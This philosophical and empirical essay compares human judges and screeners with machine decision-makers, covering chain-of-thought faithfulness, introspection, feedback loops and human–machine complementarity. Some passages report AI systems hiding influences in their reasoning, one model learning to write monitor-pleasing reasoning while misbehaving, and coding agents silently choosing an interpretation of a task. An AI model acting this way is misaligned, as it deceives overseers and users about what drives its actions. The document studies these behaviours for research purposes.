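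Two judges could make exactly the same rulings even if one stops at a missed hearing and the other always adds up points for three facts. An experimenter can't copy signals from one judge's brain to the other's, but could show them case files on a screen with each fact hidden behind a button. The first judge would press one button for some defendants and three for others, while the second would press all three every time.

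## What is lost when a decision is reduced to its output?

A clerk who has to arrange a defendant's release needs only the judge's ruling. The defendant may also want to know the reason, and an appeal court may want to know whether another judge would have ruled the same way. Rastogi and colleagues therefore list five kinds of output: the available actions, the explanation, the stated uncertainty, the consistency of the decisions and the time they take. Several of the differences they describe between people and machines have since narrowed.

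### Actions and speed

In an example from Rastogi and colleagues, tutoring software can offer a pupil a well-timed hint, while a teacher can also comfort the pupil or go back to an earlier topic. A language model can now attempt all of these in words. Developers also build agents that plan, use tools and revise their work over many steps, as Richardson and colleagues describe. Such an agent could look up a defendant's court dates, draft a release order and send reminders if a court connected it to the right systems. It could not order detention, because the law gives that power to a judge, so the inequality Aₕ ≠ Aₘ still holds in court, though now more because of differences in authority than in ability.

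Machines are still faster. The bail model scores a defendant almost instantly, and a language model can get through a long file much sooner than a judge can, even if it writes pages of reasoning first. But the whole decision process can still be slow. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that explaining decisions, letting people correct their data and reviewing appeals all take staff time, which reduces the savings that developers advertise.

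### Confidence

People tend to give only a verdict, according to Rastogi and colleagues, while statistical models can attach a probability. Language models can do either. A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events rated at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Neither people nor machines are reliably calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading language models had miscalibrated confidence when they had to work out a writer's age from the text.

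Even a calibrated risk score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. When a model gives a defendant a 30 percent risk, its training data may include thousands of similar defendants, three in ten of whom missed court, or hardly anyone like this defendant, whose real risk could be 10 percent or 60. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty that more information would reduce and "aleatoric" for the randomness that would remain. Wang and colleagues cite a study of models that predict missed court dates, in which the uncertainty about individuals was so large that people with the same true risk could end up in very different risk groups. A judge who sees only the score can't tell whether it is worth looking for more information.

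### Consistency

Rastogi and colleagues call a decision-maker consistent if it always produces the same output for the same input. They cite evidence that doctors, clinical psychologists and people in finance can judge an identical case differently on two occasions, and say that standard machine-learning algorithms do not. The bail model is consistent in this sense. Language models, however, usually pick each word at random, in proportion to its probability, so they can give different answers to the same question.

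Suppose a language model has a 60 percent chance of recommending detention for a particular file. Two runs will disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the court runs the model 11 times and takes the most common answer, the results of two such sets of runs will still disagree about 37 percent of the time. With 101 runs in each set, they will disagree about 4 percent of the time. A remedy that takes less computation is to make the model always pick the most probable word, as *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did to make its results reproducible.

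A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be sensitive to irrelevant details. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model. When the models were given sample questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as option B, they tended to choose that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. These models could still be perfectly consistent by Rastogi and colleagues' definition, because the order of the options is part of the input. A court wants the same ruling in cases that differ only in irrelevant ways, so somebody has to decide which differences are irrelevant.

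Different machines can also give different answers about the same case, as judges do. Young used three automated methods to classify whether the same 10,276 pieces of model reasoning were honest about an outside influence. The share classified as honest varied by 12.9 percentage points between methods. For one type of influence, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These results suggest that a court using several models would still have conflicting answers to resolve. They don't show whether judges or models vary more, because the figures can't be compared directly with the gap between strict and lenient judges in New York.

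Variation within one judge is harder to measure because a judge can't hear the same case twice as if for the first time. The New York judges did worse than a model of their own rulings, which suggests that some of their variation was harmful but doesn't show how often a judge would have ruled differently on the same case. Researchers can measure this kind of variation in a language model by giving it the same case repeatedly.

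### Why a trace is not a reason

Rastogi and colleagues write that people's explanations may not match how they decided, "whereas with ML models we can always trace the precise computational steps". For the bail model, the trace is a long list of small numbers, one from each tree, that add up to the score. This trace is accurate and complete, but a defendant could not use it to argue for release.

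The trace of a language model is even less readable. Keller and Eisenmann note that the model converts input text to output text through a well-defined series of matrix multiplications. But training automatically sets the billions of numbers in those matrices, and nobody can easily say what procedure they implement.

Researchers can sometimes trace part of the procedure that produced an output. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, along with other features that did calculations. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The trace contradicted this explanation, and the researchers could not have discovered that from the answer, 95.

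Anthropic has tried to automatically translate a model's internal signals into sentences. One model describes a signal in words, a second model tries to rebuild the signal from the description, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate copy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can pass this test without being true. Suppose a description reads "this signal responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news". If the part about "sorry" is enough to rebuild the signal, the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the description's score. The tool's developers also advise users to treat its descriptions as hypotheses and test them in other ways.

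### How well people know their own reasons

The classic evidence about people comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which concluded that we may have little or no direct access to our higher mental processes and are sometimes unaware of something that strongly influenced us. In one of the studies, passers-by compared items of clothing arranged in random order and strongly favoured the one on the far right. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

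Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that an effect measured across a group doesn't show which individuals were wrong about themselves. Suppose the rightmost of four items gets 40 percent of the choices instead of 25. Of every 40 people who choose it, 25 would have done so anyway, and they are right to say that its position made no difference. Philosophers still debate the study, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers who think it discredits introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

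Later experiments on "choice blindness" avoid Smith and Miller's objection because the researchers recorded each person's choice. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many people didn't notice and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared the wording of these explanations with that of explanations for real choices and found few systematic differences, so a listener would have had little chance of telling them apart.

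People's reports of their reasons seem to combine feedback with the internal evidence for their choice. In a later study, misleading feedback affected the reports more when that evidence was weak. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between reporting what one was attending to and explaining why one did something, which takes further inference. A judge may correctly remember noticing a missed hearing but be wrong about whether it decided the case.

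### Do models write down what moved them?

Researchers test language models much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is C, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. They can also run the question without the hint, so they know when the hint changed the answer, whereas nobody knew which individual shoppers had been influenced.

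In a 2025 study of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on model family and training method than on size, and they also depended on the hint. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

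How much people learn about a decision also depends on which part of the output they read. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a judge who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

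Young's scoring methods differ by 12.9 points, so any single rate is uncertain, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written steps tend to reflect the real process on tasks the model could not do without them, which makes the reasoning more trustworthy there. On other tasks, the reasoning can be "performative", continuing long after the answer is fixed. If a language model's recommendation to detain is fixed as soon as it has processed the charge, the three paragraphs of balanced reasoning that follow may have no effect on the recommendation.

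*Position* (2026) describes tests of a model's stated reasons that alter the factors cited as decisive and check whether the answer changes as those reasons imply. If the stated reason is two missed hearings, for example, the model's recommendation should change when the file lists none. Training can also make models' self-reports more accurate. In research that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews, developers gave models random preferences and then trained them on examples of accurate self-description. On new topics, the weights the models reported correlated at about 0.75 with the weights behind their choices. But the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing how they decided.

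A model's fluent admission of bias is poor evidence of self-knowledge. In the study of the seventeen-year-old's answer, researchers revealed the truth at the end of 603 sessions and asked the models to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only four sessions. The model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

Barez and colleagues think we should expect more of machines than of people, partly because we can inspect a model's internal signals and have no right to inspect a person's. They also point out that training can teach a model to separate its reasoning from its behaviour. When developers in one experiment rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, it learned to write such reasoning and misbehave anyway. This is a good reason to check the explanations of any model that was rewarded in training for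 how its explanations look. It isn't a reason to trust a judge's explanations more, since judges also know that an appeal court may read theirs.

### What a correct prediction leaves undecided

Before Rastogi and colleagues treated prediction and decision as interchangeable, Jon Kleinberg and others had defended a version of this view with the example of an umbrella. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so a good forecast is nearly all you need to decide whether to take one. Bail is different because the judge's decision affects the outcome. Suppose Clark and Davis each have a 40 percent risk of missing court, Clark because he forgets appointments and Davis because he plans to leave the state. A text message might cut Clark's risk to 10 percent and do nothing about Davis's. An accurate model gives them the same score because it estimates only O(X, release), the outcome if the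 defendant is released, while the judge needs O(X, a), the outcome under each available action a.

Wang and colleagues define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future, then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. They raise seven objections to it and find evidence that all seven apply to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in many American courts. The examples in the table come from COMPAS, the PSA and bail decisions in general.

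| Objection | Example from the courts |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Raising bail because of a predicted offence can make an offence more likely |
| The target is a proxy | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| The training data come from a different population | In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its data, so courts detain too many people |
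| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula using two facts about a defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Errors affect groups unequally | False alarms from COMPAS were more common in one group than another |
| People can't properly contest the result | Mistakes in criminal records led to wrong COMPAS scores that defendants could not challenge |
| People adapt to the tool | COMPAS asks defendants whether some people deserve rough treatment, and they can guess what to answer |

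They looked for these problems in eight applications, from hiring to life insurance, and found at least partial evidence of every problem in all eight. In their 2023 draft, they concluded that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they wrote instead that the approach fails "on its own terms".

These objections show that accuracy alone can't justify a decision. But several apply equally to judges, who also predict badly and hear from defendants who have learned what to say, so the list doesn't show that courts should go back to unaided judgment. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

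Even a perfectly calibrated score can produce unequal errors. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and in both, people rated high-risk miss court 60 percent of the time and people rated low-risk miss it 20 percent of the time. The first group has 500 high-risk people and the second has 250. If the court jails everyone rated high-risk, it jails 200 of the 600 people in the first group who would have come to court, or 33 percent. In the second group it jails 100 of 700, or 14 percent. A rating means the same risk in both groups, but the court jails people who would have come to court at more than twice the rate in the first group. Whether that is acceptable depends on which harms the court ought to count, and more accurate data on the same defendants won't answer that.

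### The court around the score

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of a whole legal system, not of a tool inside it. A risk model outputs a score, which the court may use in deciding on release, bail or detention. A vendor might guarantee that certain cutoffs will keep racial disparities below some limit. The guarantee fails if judges follow the score for some defendants and override it for others, so evaluating it requires knowing how judges respond to the score.

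A record of outcomes also leaves out how people reached them. In an example from Selbst and colleagues, an employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the worker loses the job either way. A defendant jailed because of two missed hearings can reply that the record belongs to somebody else, or that one hearing clashed with a hospital appointment, whereas one jailed because of a score of 5 has nothing specific to answer.

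A judge's written reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe the judge's thinking, because an appeal court can check whether it is true and whether the law allows it. A language model can also write a reason, which a court can check against the case file in the same way. But this check won't reveal an influence that the reason omits, such as race, so courts need both reasons that people can contest and independent tests of what affects the decisions.

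### Writing the objections into the description

A defender of the four-part scheme can reply that all of this fits into it. F can include any harm that jail does and penalise unequal errors if they matter, and A can include text messages if they work. The notation doesn't require F to be predictive accuracy.

This reply largely succeeds for the range of actions. Once the court adds "release with reminders" to A, Clark and Davis are no longer alike, because their outcomes under that action differ. But the court then needs evidence about what each action causes, which old records of released defendants may not provide. Wang and colleagues accept that causal methods can help, but these require more data and stronger assumptions. All four later wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) with some thirty other researchers, and its title implies that researchers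 can close the gap between prediction and intervention.

The reply works less well for the choice of harms. F can include any set of weights, but their inclusion is not evidence that they are right or that the person who chose them had the authority to do so. Selbst and colleagues add that ideas of fairness are contested and change over time, while code fixes one version. But statutes also fix rules in writing, and a legislature can amend a published F in the same way. A published F would also be easier to criticise than the unstated weights in a judge's head. The problem is more serious when a private company picks the target and the government buys the tool without noticing that it has bought a policy, which Wang and colleagues say often happens.

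Describing a decision by its inputs and outputs only partly captures the reasons for it. We could define an action as a ruling together with a written explanation, and require that the ruling stay the same when only the defendant's race changes, which would catch some forbidden reasons. But one judge might count an out-of-state address against a defendant because of the distance to court, and another might do so to jail more outsiders. If they give the address the same weight, they have the same policy π.

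Neither π nor F captures responsibility. Two courts could use the same policy and get the same results, even if only one lets defendants see their data, appeal and question an official who has to defend the ruling. To describe the difference, we would have to describe the court as well as the decision-maker, as Selbst and colleagues recommend. Richardson and colleagues say that debates in which language models challenge one another's answers have so far only displayed accountability, without providing it. The Dutch prime minister and the whole cabinet resigned after the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, which Wang and colleagues blame on an automated system that people could not properly contest.

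## Does the scheme fit agents that change what they will perceive next?

When someone reports a child to a welfare agency, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate. Some agencies give the screener a model's recommendation. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the model may only be able to recommend for or against an investigation from the information it has, whereas a screener can phone other people who know the case to ask for more. They list this as a difference in the available actions, A.

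Unlike the other actions in A, which settle the case, a phone call changes the facts X on which the screener will decide. The notation ends with the outcome O(X, a) and has no step leading back to a new X. Philosophers objected to this one-way picture of perception and action long before anyone compared people with machine-learning models.

### The child and the candle

John Dewey's 1896 paper *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* criticised the idea that behaviour consists of a stimulus, some processing in the nervous system and then a response. The stock example was a child who sees a candle, reaches for it and gets burned. On the usual account, the light is a stimulus and reaching is the response. The burn is then a new stimulus, and the child responds by pulling the hand away. Dewey accepted this account as "a rough practical way of representing the process" but thought it was bad psychology.

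Dewey began with the act of looking. The child's head and eye movements affect what the child sees. Sight then guides the arm all the way to the candle, while reaching keeps the eyes on the flame. The burn completes this activity instead of starting a separate one, which is why the child can learn from it and see the next candle as something that hurts. Dewey called the whole process a circuit and the reflex arc only a segment of it.

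The argument is clearest when a child hesitates to reach for a bright light. Suppose that such lights have sometimes been fun to play with, sometimes led to food and sometimes burned the child's fingers. The child has to work out what kind of light this is before deciding whether to reach, so "the stimulus is something to be discovered". Similarly, a screener who hears that a boy has a bruised arm knows that the bruise could come from abuse or a football match, and phones the school to find out which.

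Dewey thought stimulus and response were distinct roles, but that one event could play both. For example, the teacher's answer is a result of the screener's call and also information for the screener's decision. The four-part scheme can accommodate this if we always specify which decision "input" and "output" refer to. But Dewey's argument counts against treating X as a file that is complete before the agent does anything. That description fits a clerk who scores a defendant on the PSA much better than it fits the screener.

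### Thought as the filling

The philosopher Susan Hurley, in *The shared circuits model (SCM)* (2008), called the one-way picture the "classical sandwich". Perception is the input from the world, action is the output to it, and thought is the filling between them. Hurley argued that the mind need not have this structure, and that perception and action use the same processes in some domains. She proposed that more complex abilities build on the feedback an animal uses to control its movements, but she did not claim that this could explain all thought.

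According to Hurley's *Perception and action* (2001), the traditional view assumes that causes run mainly from perception to action, and that perception and action are merely means to each other. The screener's phone calls count against the first assumption but not the second, since phoning is a means of getting information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* treats this kind of dependence of perception on action as uncontroversial and gives the example of walking around a room, sniffing, to find the source of a bad smell.

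*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* reviews the cases Hurley used to argue for a closer connection. Someone with a paralysed eye who tries to turn it may see the scene move, although the image on the eye has not changed. According to one explanation, the brain uses a copy of its command to the eye muscles to predict how the image should shift, and the person perceives movement when the image stays where it is. The same sensory input can therefore go with different experiences, depending on what the person is trying to do. Conversely, people who get used to distorting goggles report that things look much as they did before, although the input to their eyes is still distorted.

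These cases are a problem for the notation because s(X) makes the agent's perception depend on the facts alone. We could replace it with s(X, a), where a is the action the agent is attempting. This is a small change, but it means we can't list what an agent perceives before we know what it is doing.

Hurley also objected to identifying perception with input and action with output, because people perceive and act, while inputs and outputs are signals that enter and leave a nervous system. But she didn't think loops among these signals were enough to prove that perception and action are inseparable. In a description of a judge, "input" might mean the light that reaches the judge's eyes or the missed hearing that the judge notices in the file. The bail model's input is unambiguous because the model receives the number of missed hearings directly.

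### The governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder took the objection further in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example was the device James Watt used in the late eighteenth century to control the speed of steam engines. *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* (Eliasmith, 1997) explains how the device works and criticises what van Gelder inferred from it.

A steam engine in a mill should run at a steady speed even when workers connect or disconnect machines. A programmed computer could do this by measuring the engine's speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to turn the steam valve, turning it, and starting again. Watt's governor regulates the speed without these separate stages, using an upright spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. Two hinged arms on the spindle each carry a weight at the end, and a linkage connects the arms to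 the valve.

Suppose the workers disconnect a loom. The engine has less to drive, so it speeds up, and the spindle speeds up with it. The arms swing outwards and upwards, which narrows the valve. Less steam reaches the engine, and it slows down. If it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again. The engine settles slightly above its old speed, because the arms have to stay a little higher to keep the valve narrower.

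We can calculate where the arms settle. If the spindle turns at a steady Ω radians per second, an arm of length l hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = g / (l × Ω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. A half-metre arm hangs at about 39 degrees when the spindle makes 48 turns a minute. If the spindle turns 10 percent faster, the angle rises to about 50 degrees, so a small change in speed moves the valve a good deal.

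While the speed is changing, the arms lag slightly behind. Their position depends on how fast the engine has been running, and the engine's speed depends on where the arms have been. Both change continuously, so the governor never finishes measuring before it starts to act. Van Gelder concluded that the governor neither represents the engine's speed nor computes anything, and suggested that the mind may be more like a governor than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

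William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because the valve responds to the speed only through that angle. Eliasmith accepts van Gelder's description of the governor but doubts that we can learn much about minds from it. The Turing machine has a mathematical definition, from which one can prove that other systems are equivalent to it, whereas the governor is a single physical device, and van Gelder gave no rule for deciding which other systems are relevantly similar. Eliasmith adds that the psychologists who built van Gelder's main psychological example, a model of how people decide to eat, described their work as computational.

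The four-part scheme doesn't depend on who is right about representation. The governor's task is to keep the speed steady, its input is the turning of the spindle, and its output is the opening of the valve. A description at Marr's computational level does not require separate stages between input and output. But to predict whether the engine will settle, or explain why it doesn't, we need to describe the governor and the engine together. The same governor may hold one engine steady and make another speed up and slow down repeatedly, because the second engine responds differently to changes in steam.

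### Three steps of a screening

Someone who wants to keep the input–output form can define the policy over histories. At each step t the agent makes an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. Instead of assigning an action to the facts of a case, the policy assigns one to everything that has happened so far:

aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

The screener's phone call is then an ordinary output, and the teacher's answer is part of the next input. Here is such a policy applied to 100 made-up reports, 20 of which concern a child who is being harmed.

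| History so far | Action | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| The report | Phone the school | 100 |
| The report, call to the school, teacher not worried | Close the case | 68 |
| The report, call to the school, teacher worried | Phone the doctor | 32 |
| The same, then call to the doctor, who gives a harmless explanation | Close the case | 13 |
| The same, then call to the doctor, who has no explanation | Investigate | 19 |

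Suppose that missing a harmed child counts as 5 units of harm and investigating a family without cause counts as 1. If the screener had only the reports and could not tell them apart, closing every case would miss 20 children, for a total of 100 units. Investigating every family would be a little better, with 80 needless investigations and a total of 80 units.

The teacher is worried about 16 of the 20 harmed children and 16 of the other 80. If the screener phones the school and investigates only when the teacher is worried, the agency carries out 16 needless investigations and misses four harmed children, at a cost of 36. Among the children the teacher is worried about, the doctor then gives a harmless explanation for 12 of the 16 who are safe and, mistakenly, for one of the 16 who were harmed. With both calls, the agency carries out four needless investigations and misses five harmed children,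 at a cost of 29.

This reply meets much of the objection. We can now explain why the screener phones the school even though the call by itself protects nobody. The call's value comes from the decisions that follow, so F has to evaluate the whole policy. A screener who phones may also do better than a model without being a better judge of reports. But the comparison needs data on what people would have answered. An agency's records contain a teacher's answer only when a screener phoned the school, much as court records show who missed court only among the defendants whom judges released.

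The drawback is that the policy becomes very large. If there are ten possible observations and three possible actions at every step, the policy needs 10 entries for the first step, 300 for the second, 9,000 for the third and about 200 trillion for the tenth. Leaving out histories that contain actions the agent would never have taken still leaves ten billion entries for the tenth step. No agency will ever have enough cases to estimate most of these entries.

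In practice, a summary of the history is often enough. The screener could replace the history with the probability of harm and a note of whom they have already phoned. That probability is 20 percent after the report, 50 percent once the teacher is worried and 79 percent if the doctor has no explanation. For the governor, the angle of the arms and how fast they are moving summarise everything in the past that affects the valve. But a screener could follow the policy in the table without tracking probabilities. If one screener updates a probability and another follows a checklist, they may be only weakly equivalent even though they have the same policy.

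The longer input also makes it harder to see what the agent has learned. Dewey's child follows the same π before and after the burn, because the burn is one more entry in the history. This works as a definition, but it leaves out how the burn changed what the child saw in a candle, which is what Dewey wanted to explain. Almost any agent fits this form, including the governor, so we can't infer from the fit whether an agent measures, calculates and acts in separate stages.

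### Where the agent ends

To write down a history of observations and actions, we have to know where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), the AI theorists Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant questioned the assumption that this boundary is clear. They compared someone playing a video game with a robot acting in the real world. The player is outside the game, sees it through a screen and affects it through buttons, so the inputs and outputs are clear. The robot is part of the world it is trying to understand. It is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and it is made of the same kind of matter as everything else, so its actions can also change the robot itself.

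One of their examples shows why this matters for O(X, a). An agent that knows its own program can take $5 or $10, and it decides by looking for proofs of what follows from each choice. In logic, "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the $10, because a conditional statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove this statement, take the $5 because of it, and so make the statement true. The video-game player doesn't have this problem, because the game determines what every button would do, including the ones the player never presses.

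This is mainly a problem for someone designing an agent that reasons about itself. A researcher studying a screener from the outside can usually compare what happens after different actions without proving anything about the screener's mind. But the researcher still has to decide what counts as part of the screener. If the screener writes a note during one call and reads it before the next, the note could count as an output that later becomes an input, or as part of the screener's memory, which belongs under internal processing. The two descriptions give the screener a different π, even though the events are the same.

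Language-model agents make this choice harder. Many keep notes that they read in later sessions. Richardson and colleagues also mention a coding assistant that its developers retrain every few hours on data from many users' sessions. Someone who asks this assistant the same question in the morning and in the afternoon may get different answers because of what other people did in between. A policy that covers this change would need a history of all those users' sessions and of the retraining.

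Where we draw the boundary also affects what we conclude about an agent's abilities. Richardson and colleagues ask whether agents return to a problem over time and carry forward what they have learned. For machines, they do not count notes that the agent reads back, because they require the agent itself to carry the earlier work. But their biological examples of the same ability include the trails that ants build up over time, and they describe the slime that a slime mould leaves behind as a memory stored in its environment. One could defend this by treating the trails as part of the colony, but would then need a reason not to treat the notes as part of the machine.

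### When the task changes on the way

The scheme also assumes that the agent has its task before it starts work. Suppose a screener has to decide whether parents are neglecting a child who comes to school cold and tired. After two phone calls, the screener learns that the family's heating has broken and they can't afford to repair it. The useful question is now how to get the heating fixed, which was not part of the original task.

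Richardson and colleagues treat this kind of change as central to intelligence. In their view, intelligence is the process of trying, failing and revising, and a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that process. They list seven features of the process: a solver tries and revises solutions, returns to the problem over time, copes with uncertainty, responds to the material, judges which problems are worth solving, answers to other people, and changes as a result of the work. They present this view as a starting point, not a finding.

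They do cite evidence that the process affects what people can do later. In a field experiment in secondary-school mathematics, students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more practice problems, but when they lost access, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A description of the completed problems alone would have missed it. The experiment shows that working through problems helps build an ability. It doesn't show that the ability consists in the work, or that the correctness of a proof depends on how many attempts its author needed.

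A useful description of the screener's task would record both the question they started with and the question they ended with. A defender of the scheme could say that the task never changed, because it was always to protect the child's welfare and asking about the heating was a way to do that. But one can nearly always find a broader F like this afterwards. Dewey warned against a similar move, in which a psychologist takes something true only of the finished process and reads it back into the steps that led there. An objective as broad as "the child's welfare" is also compatible with so many decisions that it hardly helps us to say which were mistakes.

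Richardson and colleagues claim that current AI agents do not make this kind of change. When a test fails, a coding agent changes its plan but not its understanding of the task. They rated nine kinds of agent, from early prompting methods to systems that automate research, on the seven features. By their ratings, most of the agents try out solutions, and those that use tools respond to the results, but none really frames its own problem. Even the research systems propose and rank hypotheses by fixed criteria, for an objective that a person has set.

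This claim is stronger than the evidence for it. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments about idealised types of system, and their study produced no new data. For coding agents, they cite *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), in which Ji and colleagues gave agents incomplete instructions. According to Richardson and colleagues, such agents mostly assume one reading of the task and don't tell the user that they have made a choice. This is a fault, but an agent that fills in a missing part of its task has framed the problem to some extent, even if badly and without saying so. Richardson and colleagues also acknowledge that coding agents sometimes ask the user what an unclear task means.

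They also cite a study by Rmus and colleagues, who gave 30 cognitive tasks to people and to leading AI agents. Measures of how the solvers worked could be used to distinguish people from machines even on tasks where both did equally well. This is good evidence that people and machines processed the tasks differently, but not that the machines were unable to revise a problem. The fact that a person sets every agent's objective doesn't show this either, because a legislature also sets the bail judge's objective.

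A better test would give people and agents the same task with a flaw that appears only partway through. For example, they could try to make a program pass a test, then discover that the test contradicts the program's specification. A solver who revises only the plan will keep changing the program, while one who revises the problem will report that the test is wrong. Richardson and colleagues propose tests of this general kind, and say that existing benchmarks cover parts of some of them but have not been used to compare people with machines.

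They also suggest rewarding agents for revising the problem when new results call for it. Such a reward would need careful design, because an agent could also revise a hard problem into an easier one. For example, a screening agent could replace "find out whether this child is safe" with "complete the file".

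## Does the scheme predict when people and machines decide better together?

A child-welfare agency that gives its screeners a model's recommendations hopes that a screener and the model will decide better together than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity, or synergy, and it requires more than improving the screener's decisions. Suppose a screener working alone is right in 70 percent of cases, the model in 80 percent, and a screener who sees the model's recommendation in 75 percent. The recommendation helps the screener, but the agency would make fewer mistakes by using the model alone.

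Rastogi and colleagues devised the four-part scheme so that researchers could say in advance why they expect complementarity. The most practical test of the scheme is therefore how human–machine teams perform.

### Sharing out the weight

Rastogi and colleagues treat a joint decision as a weighted average of two predictions:

π = wₕπₕ + wₘπₘ

The weights lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1 and can differ from case to case. If the human estimates a defendant's risk at 20 percent and the machine estimates it at 40 percent, a weight of 0.3 for the human and 0.7 for the machine gives a joint prediction of 34 percent. If one party's weight is 1, that party decides the case alone. The pair is complementary if its policy scores higher on the objective F than either party's own policy.

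Two measures describe how the best weights divide the work between the human (wₕ) and the machine (wₘ). Within-case complementarity is 1 minus the average of (wₕ − wₘ)², so it is highest when both contribute equally to every case. Across-case complementarity is the variance of the weights, so it is highest when each decides half of the cases alone.

| Human's weight in four cases | Within-case | Across-case |
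|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.84 | 0 |

In the last row, the two weights differ by 0.4 in every case, and 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The paper also prints 0.84 for the across-case measure, but this is a misprint, because weights that never change have a variance of 0.

Both measures depend only on the weights, so they don't show how much the pair gains by deciding together. Rastogi and colleagues say the second and third rows both demonstrate complementarity, but that holds only if those weights lead to better decisions than either party makes alone. A court could give its judges a weight of 0.3 in every case and still make worse decisions than the model would alone.

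### Ten features

Rastogi and colleagues then simulated two sources of complementarity, different information and different objectives. The outcome was the sum of ten equally useful features and random noise, all with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The human and the machine learned from 8,000 cases to predict the outcome from the features they could see. The researchers then calculated the weights that minimized squared error on another 2,000 cases.

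In the first simulation, the human and the machine shared some features and split the rest equally. As they shared more, within-case complementarity fell and across-case complementarity rose. This suggests that parties with separate information should both contribute to every case, while those with similar information might divide the cases between them. One passage of the paper reverses this, but the caption to the results agrees with the setup. In another simulation, the human saw nine features and the machine saw only the tenth. The more informative that feature was, the more the machine contributed to each case.

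Suppose the human and the machine each see five of the ten features, with none in common. The human predicts the sum of the five visible features, so the average squared error is 5 from the missing features plus 1 from the noise, or 6. The machine's error is also 6. An equal average of the two predictions includes half of every feature. The ten missing halves contribute 10 × (½)² = 2.5, and the noise brings the error to 3.5. Adding the two predictions instead recovers all ten features and leaves only the noise, an error of 1.

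Averaging therefore loses much of the information that only one party has. If the human's features sum to 4 and the machine's to 3, the best prediction is 7, but no weighted average can be higher than 4. The loss is even greater when one party has most of the features. A human with nine of ten features has an error of 2. Averaging with a machine that has the tenth reduces this only to 1.9, even with the best fixed weights, while adding the two predictions reduces it to 1.

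Weights that change from case to case do better than a fixed average, but Rastogi and colleagues chose them on cases whose outcomes they already knew. If the outcome lies between the two predictions, some weighted average of them matches it exactly. Otherwise, it is best to give all the weight to the closer prediction. The table shows the average squared errors that follow from the setup.

| Method | No shared features | Eight shared features |
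|---|---|---|
| Either party alone | 6 | 2 |
| Fixed equal average | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Weights chosen with the outcomes known | 1.44 | 0.78 |
| Best prediction from all ten features | 1 | 1 |

Nobody can predict the noise, so an average error below 1 is possible only with hindsight. The simulated gains are therefore an upper limit, and Rastogi and colleagues call the joint decision-maker idealised. Hindsight also affects their advice about dividing the cases. The outcome lies between the two predictions in about 45 percent of cases when the parties share no features and in 33 percent when they share eight. In the remaining cases the best weights give all the weight to one party, but an agency can use this only if it can tell beforehand which party will be closer.

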